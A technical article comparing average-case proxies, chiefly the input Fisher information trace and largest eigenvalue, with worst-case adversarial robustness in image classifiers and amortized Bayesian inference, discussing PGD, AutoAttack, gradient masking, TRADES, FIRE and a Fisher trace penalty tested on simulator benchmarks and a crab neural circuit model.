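# Average-case proxies for worst-case robustness to adversarial perturbations

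## Worst-case robustness and the averages that stand in for it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes. Neural networks do this very accurately on ordinary photographs, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make the same network give a wrong answer. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model's output as wrong or as different as possible. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance. A network can therefore tolerate almost every small disturbance and still fail on a particular one, and a test with random disturbances will usually miss it.

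Searching for the worst perturbation to every input takes a lot of computation, and proving that no harmful one exists takes far more. So people who train and test models often replace the maximum over perturbations with an average-case proxy, meaning a quantity averaged over inputs, perturbations or predicted outputs. Examples include the error rate under random noise and the average size of a gradient. These quantities take little computation and are easy to optimize, and some of them have theorems that relate them to the worst case. The connection is weaker than it looks, and how weak depends a good deal on what the average is taken over.

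### What counts as robust

Robustness is defined relative to a set of allowed changes. The usual set is a perturbation ball of radius ε, which contains every change δ whose length in a stated norm is at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the most common ball has ℓ∞ radius 8/255, so each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image may change by up to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

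A model is robust at an input if it predicts the same class everywhere in the ball around that input. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that a randomly drawn input is both correctly classified and robust. Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so in practice robust accuracy means the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. That number is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it.

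For training, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

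### Why the inner maximum is hard

Many of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If it were fixed which units are on and which are off, the network would be a linear function and the maximum would be easy to find. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

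Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks for an assignment that satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three true-or-false terms. For each clause, a small group of units computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁+q₂+q₃)), which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds these values, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if the input satisfies every clause. A fast verifier that was always correct could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is unlikely to be possible.

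Making a network small or slightly random does not, in general, make exact verification easy. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether a violation exists stays NP-complete for ReLU networks with a single input number and four units per layer, and that proving the absence of a violation is coNP-complete. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases need not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights. Even with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise added to every weight and bias, no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

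These results concern the worst possible network. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard cases, and researchers did use the Reluplex program to prove several properties of the 300-unit aircraft networks. But image classifiers are much larger, and for most purposes researchers use attacks instead.

### PGD, adversarial training and AutoAttack

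The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the input or at a random point of the ball, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a step that increases the loss (despite the word "descent"), returns to the nearest point of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. PGD can stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from two datasets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

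At every step of adversarial training, PGD perturbs the current batch of inputs, and the trainer updates the weights on the perturbed versions. Each PGD step requires an additional forward and backward pass through the network, which is the main computational burden that proxies try to avoid. Even with this extra computation, adversarial training does not guarantee worst-case robustness. The loss that PGD finds is at most the true maximum and usually somewhat lower, so the training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues note.

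An attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a model gives its answer a probability very near 1, the gradient of that loss nearly vanishes, and rounding can make it exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was exactly zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) by a constant restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness without changing any of the model's decisions. This condition is generally called gradient masking, meaning that gradients are small or useless to an attacker although nearby errors remain.

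Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third is a gradient-based attack called FAB, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, with a mean accuracy of 87.5% on unchanged images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively.

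### Averages over data, over noise and over predictions

The symbol E, for "expected value", can hide very different operations.

The min-max objective takes the maximum over perturbations for each data point, then averages over the data points. Robust accuracy, the standard measure of worst-case robustness, likewise takes the worst case over perturbations for each image and then averages over the images. It is therefore worst-case only over perturbations, and a robust accuracy of 75% does not show which quarter of the images fails. The choice of average can also change which model looks more robust. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, computed a worst-direction sensitivity for each image in a CIFAR-10 sample. By the mean of these sensitivities, a vision transformer looked more robust than a ResNet-18 (0.61 against 0.77, lower being better).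 By the mean of their reciprocals, the ResNet looked more robust (124.6 against 77.4, higher being better). A reciprocal is very large when the sensitivity is close to zero, so the images on which a model is least sensitive dominate the second mean.

An average over random perturbations replaces the inner maximum itself. The tester draws δ from a distribution such as a Gaussian and records the mean loss or the error rate. Harmful but rare directions contribute almost nothing to either.

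The remaining kind keeps the image and the perturbation fixed and averages over labels, weighting each by the probability the model gives it and ignoring the true label. The input Fisher information matrix, a common starting point for proxies, is such an average, and Zhang and colleagues stress that its randomness comes from the model's predictions, not from random inputs or weights. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on poisoned training data, instead uses "input Fisher" for a matrix built from gradients of the training loss and averaged over the data, so theorems about one matrix do not necessarily apply to the other.

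### The input Fisher information matrix

For a classifier that outputs probabilities p(y|x), the matrix is

F(x) = E over y∼p(y|x) of [ ∇ₓ log p(y|x) ∇ₓ log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

For each label, the gradient points in the input direction that increases that label's log-probability fastest. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a square matrix with one row and one column per input coordinate, and F(x) is the weighted mean of these matrices. F(x) uses derivatives with respect to the input, with the model's weights held fixed, whereas the better-known Fisher information matrix in machine learning uses derivatives with respect to the weights.

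The reason to care about F(x) is its link to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Write pₖ for the probability of class k. Then the change in the prediction when x moves to x+δ is

KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x+δ)) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) [ log pₖ(x+δ) − log pₖ(x) ]

For a small δ, the bracket is approximately δᵀ∇log pₖ + ½ δᵀ(∇² log pₖ)δ. The first-order terms cancel: Σₖ pₖ∇log pₖ equals Σₖ∇pₖ, and since the probabilities always sum to 1, their gradients sum to zero. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) reaches the same point by noting that the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so its slope there must vanish. For the second-order terms, use the identity

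∇² log pₖ = ∇²pₖ / pₖ − ∇log pₖ ∇log pₖᵀ

Weighted by pₖ and summed, the first part again gives zero and the second gives −F(x). The minus sign in front of the sum turns this positive, which leaves

KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ

The eigenvectors of F(x) are perpendicular, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the sensitivity in that direction. Splitting δ among several eigenvectors gives a weighted mean of their eigenvalues, so the worst small perturbation of length ε lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Its effect is about ½ε²λmax. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to replace the usual loss gradient in adversarial training.

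An eigenvector defines only a line, and the quadratic form has the same value at δ and −δ, although one may push the model toward an error and the other away from it. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, compare the losses and flip the sign if necessary. Wei and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, has no such check. It also keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the eigenvector, which suits an ℓ∞ ball, but the resulting perturbation generally does not lie on the line for which the theorem holds. The approximation is also local. A perturbation that moves every CIFAR-10 coordinate by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, and the derivation does not show that this is small enough for the approximation to hold.

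### Trace and largest eigenvalue

The trace of F(x), the sum of its diagonal entries, is also the sum of its eigenvalues: total sensitivity over all perpendicular directions instead of sensitivity in the worst one. None of the eigenvalues is negative, so the trace is at least λmax. It also cannot be arbitrarily larger. With K classes, F(x) is a combination of K gradients, and the cancellation in the derivation above ties those gradients together, so at most K−1 of them are independent. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) states this as a theorem, under the name "data information matrix", and *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) has the same bound. At most K−1 eigenvalues are then above zero, and none exceeds the largest:

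λmax ≤ tr F ≤ (K−1) λmax

For CIFAR-10, the matrix has 3,072 rows and at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the trace is at most 999 times the largest eigenvalue.

What makes the trace attractive is its price. It equals the expected squared length of a gradient,

tr F(x) = E over y∼p(y|x) of ‖∇ₓ log p(y|x)‖²

so one can draw a label from the model's own prediction, compute a single gradient and square its length. The result is right on average, with no eigenvalue computation at all. The largest eigenvalue takes more work, though less than the size of the matrix suggests. Wei and colleagues compute all K gradients and extract λmax from a K×K matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Another route is power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by F repeatedly until it lines up with the top eigenvector. With power iteration, Zhao and colleagues needed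 0.28 seconds for their attack on CIFAR-10 and 48 seconds on ImageNet, or about 3 seconds on ImageNet when they sampled labels instead of summing over all of them. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) got by with a single iteration per training step. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues found that measuring λmax on a ResNet-18 took about three times as long as running PGD, which rather defeats the purpose.

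The trace also gives the average effect of random noise. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* that if δ is Gaussian with expected squared length ε² in n dimensions, the average divergence is about (ε²/2n) tr F. The worst perturbation of length ε produces a divergence of about ½ε²λmax. With ten classes and 3,072 input dimensions, that is between 341 and 3,072 times the average for noise of the same typical length. In an appendix on Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write the largest eigenvalue in place of the trace.

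### The two-class case in numbers

With two classes and a linear model, everything can be worked out by hand. Let the first class have probability p = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ), where z = wᵀx + b. The gradient of log p is (1−p)w, and the gradient of log(1−p) is −pw. Weighting their outer products by p and 1−p gives

F = p(1−p)² wwᵀ + (1−p)p² wwᵀ = p(1−p) wwᵀ

Terzi and colleagues use this example, but they also average p(1−p) over the inputs. If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and an input has p = 0.9, then F is 0.09 times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its eigenvalues are 2.25, in the direction of w, and 0, at right angles to w. The trace equals the largest eigenvalue, as it must when K = 2.

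The model's predicted class changes at z = 0, a distance of (ln 9)/5 ≈ 0.44 from this input. The table compares the quadratic approximation with the exact divergence for steps along w, both toward and away from that boundary.

| Step length ε | ½ε²λmax | Exact KL, toward the boundary | Exact KL, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0113 | 0.0129 | 0.0099 |
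| 0.44 (reaches the boundary) | 0.217 | 0.368 | 0.127 |

At ε = 0.1 the approximation is accurate to within about 15%, but the step only lowers p from 0.90 to 0.85, and no label changes. At the distance where the label changes, the approximation gives well under two thirds of the true value. So even in a model this simple, F is least reliable for the perturbations that matter most for robust accuracy.

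With the same numbers, the result depends heavily on the choice of average. If the first class is correct, the squared gradient of the training loss is (1−p)²·25 = 0.25, a ninth of the trace. Most of the trace comes from the unlikely label, whose squared gradient is 20.25. An estimate of the trace from one sampled label is therefore 0.25 with probability 0.9 and 20.25 with probability 0.1. This estimate takes little compute and is unbiased, but it is very noisy.

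For more than two classes, the trace and the largest eigenvalue can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a ten-class model has, at some input, one eigenvalue of 4 and eight of 1, for a trace of 12. If training reduces the eight small eigenvalues to zero and lets the large one grow to 4.5, the trace falls by more than half while the model becomes more sensitive in its worst direction. The inequality limits this effect. Cutting the trace by a factor of more than K−1 must lower λmax, because the new trace is then smaller than the old largest eigenvalue. That factor must be more than 9 for ten classes and more than 999 for a thousand.

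That limit holds only at a single input, for perturbations small enough that the quadratic formula applies. Training lowers a mean over many inputs, using balls large enough to contain inputs the model misclassifies. The easiest way to lower that mean may be to change the model's confidence without changing its decisions. The question for each proxy is therefore when lowering the average also lowers the maximum.

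## A Fisher information penalty for simulation-based inference

Scientists often have a simulator that computes observations from parameters, but need to infer the parameters from an observation. For example, a program can simulate a neuron's voltage from the conductances of its membrane, but the experimenter has a voltage recording and wants the conductances. Many settings usually fit a recording about equally well, so the answer is a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters given the observation. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, found that barely visible changes to an observation can make the posteriors that neural networks estimate badly wrong. Their defence penalizes the trace of the input Fisher information matrix instead of searching for the worst change.

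### Neural posterior estimation

In this section θ stands for the simulator's parameters and φ for the network's weights. Neural posterior estimation starts from a prior, a distribution over the parameter values that are plausible before any data come in. The user draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get an observation x, and repeats this N times. A network qφ(θ|x), which takes x as input and outputs a distribution over θ, then learns by minimizing

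−(1/N) Σᵢ log qφ(θᵢ|xᵢ)

If the network is flexible enough, the expected value of this loss is lowest only when qφ(θ|x) equals the true posterior for every x that the simulator can produce. Classical methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) repeat a long computation for every new observation. This approach, called amortized inference, runs the simulations and training once, and then needs only a single forward pass for each observation. It also works for simulators that can produce samples but have no formula for how likely an observation is.

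The network's output has to represent complicated distributions, so the network usually ends in a normalizing flow. This is a series of invertible transformations that turns samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one, whose density can be computed at any point.

The network outputs a posterior rather than a class label, so Gloeckler and colleagues define the worst perturbation as the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximizes KL(qφ(θ|x) ‖ qφ(θ|x+δ)). A large divergence is not automatically a mistake, because the true posterior changes with the observation, whereas a perturbed photograph of a cat should keep its label. Gloeckler and colleagues concluded that the networks were failing after finding that simulations run with parameters from the new posterior resembled neither the original observation nor the perturbed one. They also ran MCMC on some of the perturbed observations.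 For a model of handwritten digits, the true posterior hardly moved while the network's estimate moved a great deal. For an epidemic model, the true posterior changed substantially too.

### Why the search costs more here

The KL divergence is a short sum over classes for a classifier, but an integral with no closed form for a normalizing flow. Every step of PGD must therefore draw samples from qφ, evaluate their densities and differentiate through the result. A defence that runs PGD during training repeats this work for every observation in every pass through the data.

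Gloeckler and colleagues adapted two such defences from image classification. One is adversarial training, which here minimizes −log qφ(θ|x+δ) at the perturbed observation. The other is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and its boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. TRADES therefore trains on a sum of two terms, one for accuracy on unchanged inputs and one for stability around them. In the version for inference, the loss is

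−log qφ(θ|x) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(qφ(θ|x) ‖ qφ(θ|x+δ))

where β sets the weight of the stability term. With 20 PGD steps per update and 100,000 simulations, TRADES took 2,790 seconds on average across the benchmark tasks, against 60 seconds for training without any defence. Adversarial training took 770 seconds.

### From the worst perturbation to a sampled trace

Gloeckler and colleagues keep the structure of TRADES and replace its maximum, in several steps, with something that needs no search.

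The method uses a quadratic approximation of the divergence, under which the maximum over perturbations of length ε is ½ε²λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. Penalizing this eigenvalue removes the need for PGD during training, but doesn't directly control the effect of perturbations too large for the approximation. The formula is exact at every perturbation length only when the posterior is Gaussian, with a mean that depends linearly on x and a fixed covariance.

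Next they replace λmax with the trace. The time to compute eigenvalues exactly grows with the cube of the number of values in x. Power iteration would avoid that, but it would not remove the bias from sampling. F(x) has no closed form for a flow, so one has to estimate it from draws of θ, and the largest eigenvalue of an estimated matrix is too high on average. With a single draw, the estimate has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its entire trace, even if the true sensitivity is spread evenly over many directions. The estimated trace is unbiased for any number of draws.

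The trace discards information about direction, potentially more than in a ten-class classifier, where the trace is at most nine times λmax. A flow has no classes to limit this ratio, but in the three benchmark tasks with the most complex data, a network compresses the observation to 50 numbers before the flow uses it, so F(x) has at most 50 nonzero eigenvalues. In principle, training could still cut the trace almost 50-fold without reducing the worst-case sensitivity.

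The remaining steps make the trace affordable to estimate. Gloeckler and colleagues use only five draws of θ per observation. Because the network changes little between updates, they also reuse earlier estimates through a moving average. Keeping a running value for every observation would mean storing the computation behind each one, so they store a single running gradient g with respect to the weights. One training step goes as follows:

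1. Take a batch of B simulated pairs (θ_b, x_b) and compute the ordinary loss L = −(1/B) Σ_b log qφ(θ_b|x_b).
2. For each x_b, draw N parameter vectors θ_1b, …, θ_Nb from qφ(θ|x_b).
3. Compute the estimated trace, r = (1/BN) Σ_b Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ log qφ(θ_ib|x_b)‖².
4. Update the running gradient: g ← γ∇φ r + (1−γ)g, starting from g = 0.
5. Pass ∇φ L + βg to the optimizer Adam, which changes the weights.

The moving average saves draws, but its older terms were computed with earlier network weights and on other observations. Gloeckler and colleagues set γ to 0.85, which in the algorithm as printed gives the newest batch 85% of the weight. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the moving average reduces their variance by only about a quarter. Most of the smoothing probably comes from averaging over the 512 observations in each batch.

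To check how much these shortcuts matter, Gloeckler and colleagues trained a simple Gaussian network on the digit task, where they could compute F(x) exactly. Penalties on the exact eigenvalue, the exact trace and the running estimate performed similarly at low β. Overall, the two trace penalties reduced the divergence more than the eigenvalue penalty did. However, the trace is at least as large as λmax, so the same β penalizes it more heavily, and the larger reduction does not show that the trace is a better target. Training took five hours with the exact eigenvalue and under two minutes with the running estimate.

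### Six benchmark tasks and a crab

The benchmark tasks range from a linear toy problem to simulators that scientists actually use.

| Task | Values in x | Parameters | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Predator and prey populations (Lotka–Volterra) | 100 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Handwritten digits from a generative network | 784 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Voltage of a neuron (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 200 | 7 | 100 |
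| Epidemic over time (SIR) | 50 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Epidemic on a grid (spatial SIR) | 900 | 2 | 0.1 |

Gloeckler and colleagues trained a network without defences on 100,000 simulations of each task and attacked 10,000 held-out observations with 200 steps of PGD. For comparison, they added random perturbations of the same length, which ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. PGD moved the posterior further than random noise on every task and at every length, and by several orders of magnitude on all tasks except the linear one.

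The linear task is an exception because nearly every direction is about as bad as the worst one, so an attacker gains little by choosing among them. Each observed value in that task is one parameter multiplied by a constant a, plus noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. By the formula Gloeckler and colleagues derive for such models, F(x) has one eigenvalue of a²/(σ²(σ²+a²)) per coordinate. This is 99 for a = 1 and 96 for a = 0.5, and it becomes small only if a is close to zero. With enough simulations, attacks on the trained networks came close to the exact limit ½ε²λmax. With only 1,000 simulations, they could far exceed it because the networks had not learned the correct mapping.

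Attacks also damaged the coverage of the posteriors. A 90% credible region should contain the true parameters in 90% of cases, but under strong attacks the undefended networks became overconfident and concentrated their probability around wrong values. The observations most vulnerable to attack differed considerably between types of network, and some came from parts of the parameter space with plenty of training data, so these were not simply observations that are hard for any method.

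The trace penalty, adversarial training and TRADES all made the posteriors much harder to move, by similar amounts. Training with the penalty took 250 seconds on average, about four times as long as training without a defence, a third as long as adversarial training and an eleventh as long as TRADES. However, Gloeckler and colleagues chose β by hand for each task, with values spanning five orders of magnitude, and also chose the training radius for the other two defences by hand. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty can match defences that search for adversarial perturbations after some tuning, which a user would have to repeat for a new simulator.

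Gloeckler and colleagues ran their largest test on a model of the pyloric network, a small circuit in the stomach nervous system of the crab *Cancer borealis*. The model has three neurons with eight membrane conductances each, plus seven synapses, for 31 parameters in total. Each observation is three voltage traces of 800 values each. They ran 8 million simulations, discarded the physiologically implausible ones and trained on the remaining 750,000, estimating the matrix trace in the penalty from a single draw of θ per observation. The undefended network was overconfident and easy to attack. With the penalty, the posteriors for clean and perturbed recordings matched closely, and simulations from both resembled the recordings. The test did not include adversarial training or TRADES, so it shows that the penalty works at this scale but not how well methods that search for adversarial perturbations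 during training would have worked.

### Why noise augmentation barely helped

Gloeckler and colleagues also tried noise augmentation, which trains the network on randomly perturbed observations. It improved robustness slightly, if at all, and an ensemble of ten networks did no better. The failure of noise augmentation is a little surprising, because the trace itself measures the average effect of noise.

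Once a network is close to the true posterior, training it with noise of length ε adds roughly the average divergence from Terzi and colleagues, (ε²/2n) tr F, to the loss. Noise augmentation and the trace penalty therefore both reduce tr F, but with very different weights. The noise had a radius of 1.0, which for the digit task is a length of 0.25 if the noise was scaled in the same way as the attacks. The implied weight is then 0.25²/(2 × 784), or about 0.00004, while the penalty used β = 0.01, about 250 times as large. The same calculation for the other four nonlinear tasks gives ratios between about 55 and 3,700. On the linear task the implied weight is larger than β, so the explanation does not apply to that task.

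To match the penalty on the digit task, the noise added to the training data would have to increase to a length of about 4, eight times the longest perturbation in the attacks. Noise that large hides some of the information the network should use. The penalty uses derivatives at the original observation, so it can have a large weight without changing the training data.

The simulator also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each pixel of a simulated digit, for a typical total length of 1.4. The longest adversarial perturbation had a length of 0.5. Every one of the network's 100,000 training images contained a larger random disturbance than this, but the network still failed when the direction of the perturbation was carefully chosen.

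### The price of the penalty

A network is most stable when it gives the same output for every observation. As β grows, the estimate approaches the prior, which is the best answer that does not depend on the data. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give a similar example for classification. They divide a line into short intervals with alternating labels, so that every point is within an attacker's reach of a boundary. A perfect classifier then has 100% error under attack, while one that always gives the same label is wrong only half the time.

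At moderate β, the penalty broadens posteriors. The penalized networks were underconfident on all six tasks, meaning that their credible regions contained the true parameters more often than they should, and they often stayed underconfident under strong attacks. Gloeckler and colleagues cite the argument that scientists should prefer this to overconfidence, but they acknowledge that posteriors that are always too broad slow learning from data. They also found a range of small β values over which accuracy on clean data stayed nearly constant while robustness varied greatly. At least within that range, much of the sensitivity the penalty removed was not useful for inference.

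In the linear Gaussian case, the accuracy lost to the penalty can be computed exactly. In a single coordinate of the linear task with a = 1, θ has a standard normal prior and x is θ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. If the network outputs a Gaussian with mean wx and variance s, then F = w²/s, and minimizing the expected loss plus βF gives w = 1/(1.01 + 2β) and s = 1 − w.

| β | Shift of the mean per unit of x (w) | Standard deviation (√s) | F |
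|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true posterior) | 0.990 | 0.100 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.988 | 0.109 | 82 |
| 0.01 | 0.971 | 0.171 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.826 | 0.417 | 3.9 |

At β = 0.1, the sensitivity F has fallen 25-fold, yet a perturbation still moves the mean 83% as far as before. Almost all of the reduction comes from the wider distribution. Two broad posteriors overlap more than two narrow ones, so the divergence between them is small even when their centres are far apart. In this example the network was exactly right without the penalty, which only makes it worse. In the digit task, by contrast, perturbations that hardly affected the true posterior changed the undefended network's estimates. A low divergence under attack doesn't distinguish these two situations, so a comparison with MCMC is needed. On 100 pairs of clean and perturbed observations, Gloeckler and colleagues found that the penalty moved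 the estimates for perturbed data closer to the true posterior and those for clean data further from it.

Gloeckler and colleagues' general formula covers any network with a Gaussian output whose mean is a linear function of fixed features. The penalty turns the fit of the mean into a form of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero, and adds a term to the covariance. The paper gives this term a factor of 4β/N, but setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives 2β/N. They note that the extra covariance vanishes as the number of simulations N grows. This depends on the derivation summing the ordinary loss over all simulations but averaging the penalty. The training algorithm averages both, so in practice the bias remains however many simulations one runs.

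### Keeping the search: TRADES and FIRE

All the attacks in the study follow gradients, and the penalty works by shrinking gradients, so gradient masking is possible. The comparison with MCMC does not rule it out, because it used perturbations from the same kind of attack. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would have been a useful addition.

Even a defence that searches for the worst perturbation can have this problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used TRADES to train image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. One model had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. With batches of 256 images, seven of ten runs showed a large gap between accuracy under PGD and under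 Square Attack when the stability weight was 3, and none did when it was 6. Li and colleagues suspect that the model adapts to the particular perturbations TRADES generates in training, so that most gradient-based attacks make little progress.

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, use Fisher information in a different way. Their method, FIRE, keeps the PGD search of TRADES and replaces only the KL divergence, with the square of the Fisher–Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path between two distributions when F measures the length of each small step. For a classifier it has a simple closed form:

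d = 2 arccos( Σₖ √( pₖ(x) pₖ(x+δ) ) )

For small changes, the KL divergence is about ½d², so the same matrix approximates both quantities. They differ for large changes because d never exceeds π, while the KL divergence has no upper limit. FIRE computes the distance at a perturbed input that PGD has found, so it doesn't rely on the quadratic approximation or average over directions.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, FIRE was slightly more robust than TRADES, with 51.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack against 50.5%, and had nearly the same accuracy on unchanged images (86.0% and 85.8%). In a separate comparison in the same paper, TRADES with other settings was more robust than FIRE (52.1%) but less accurate on unchanged images (84.8%). Picot and colleagues used a penalty weight of 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES, which makes the FIRE penalty four times as strong for small changes.

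Training took 11 hours with FIRE and almost 14 with TRADES. Picot and colleagues presume that the new distance is faster because it needs five operations where the KL divergence needs six. That seems unlikely to account for three hours, because passes through the network take up most of PGD's running time. FIRE also still requires a search at every step, unlike the trace penalty.

### Robust amortized inference since 2023

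Much of the later work deals with outliers and with simulators that do not match reality, rather than with small adversarial perturbations. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that train a network to represent simulated and real observations in similar ways. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the summary statistics it receives for a new observation, so that the data expected from the summary lie as close as possible to the observed data. The distance measure limits the influence of outliers, and the method has robustness guarantees. It also avoids a drawback of the trace penalty, which requires the user to choose β and retrain whenever the desired level of robustness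 changes.

*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) addresses neural likelihood estimation, where a network learns how probable the data are for given parameters and a separate step computes the posterior. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, an infinitesimal share of contaminated data can distort the posterior without limit. It then presents NSM-Bayes, a method with a proven bound on this distortion. The bound holds for the worst possible outlier and the worst parameter value, but outliers are a different kind of corruption from the small perturbations that Gloeckler and colleagues studied. The trace penalty has no comparable guarantee at any fixed radius.

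## Fisher penalties that change confidence but not robustness

The trace penalty of Gloeckler and colleagues measures sensitivity because it contains the derivative of the output with respect to the input. In an earlier defence for image classifiers, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out to penalize λmax(F), the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix. Their final penalty omits that derivative and depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a network can lower it by becoming less confident without moving any decision boundary.

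### From the largest eigenvalue to Σ 1/pᵢ

Let s = (p₁, …, p_K) be the probabilities that the softmax layer outputs for an image x. Let J be the Jacobian of s, the matrix whose row i holds the derivatives of pᵢ with respect to every pixel. By the chain rule,

F(x) = Jᵀ G J

where G is the Fisher matrix with derivatives taken with respect to s instead of x. So far this is exact. But F is very large (a million-pixel image gives it a million rows), while G has only K rows, so Shen and colleagues penalize λmax(G) in place of λmax(F). They then replace λmax(G) with the trace of G, on the grounds that the eigenvalue has no explicit formula.

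The trace is easy to compute. The derivative of log pᵢ with respect to pⱼ is 1/pᵢ if j = i and zero otherwise, so G is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ·(1/pᵢ)² = 1/pᵢ. The final training loss is

L + μ Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

where L is the ordinary loss and μ sets the weight of the penalty. (The trace turns out to be unnecessary. The largest eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, which here is 1/pᵢ for the least likely class.)

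The damage happens in the step from F to G, because J is the only part of the formula that describes how the output responds to the input. With J in place, the trace would be

tr F = Σᵢ ‖∇ₓpᵢ‖² / pᵢ

and the penalty is what remains if every gradient length is set to 1. Since ∇ₓpᵢ = pᵢ∇ₓlog pᵢ, each term of tr F equals pᵢ‖∇ₓlog pᵢ‖². When a class becomes very unlikely, its term in tr F therefore shrinks toward zero as long as the gradients of the logits stay bounded, while 1/pᵢ grows without limit. For confident predictions, the substitute moves in the opposite direction from the quantity it replaced.

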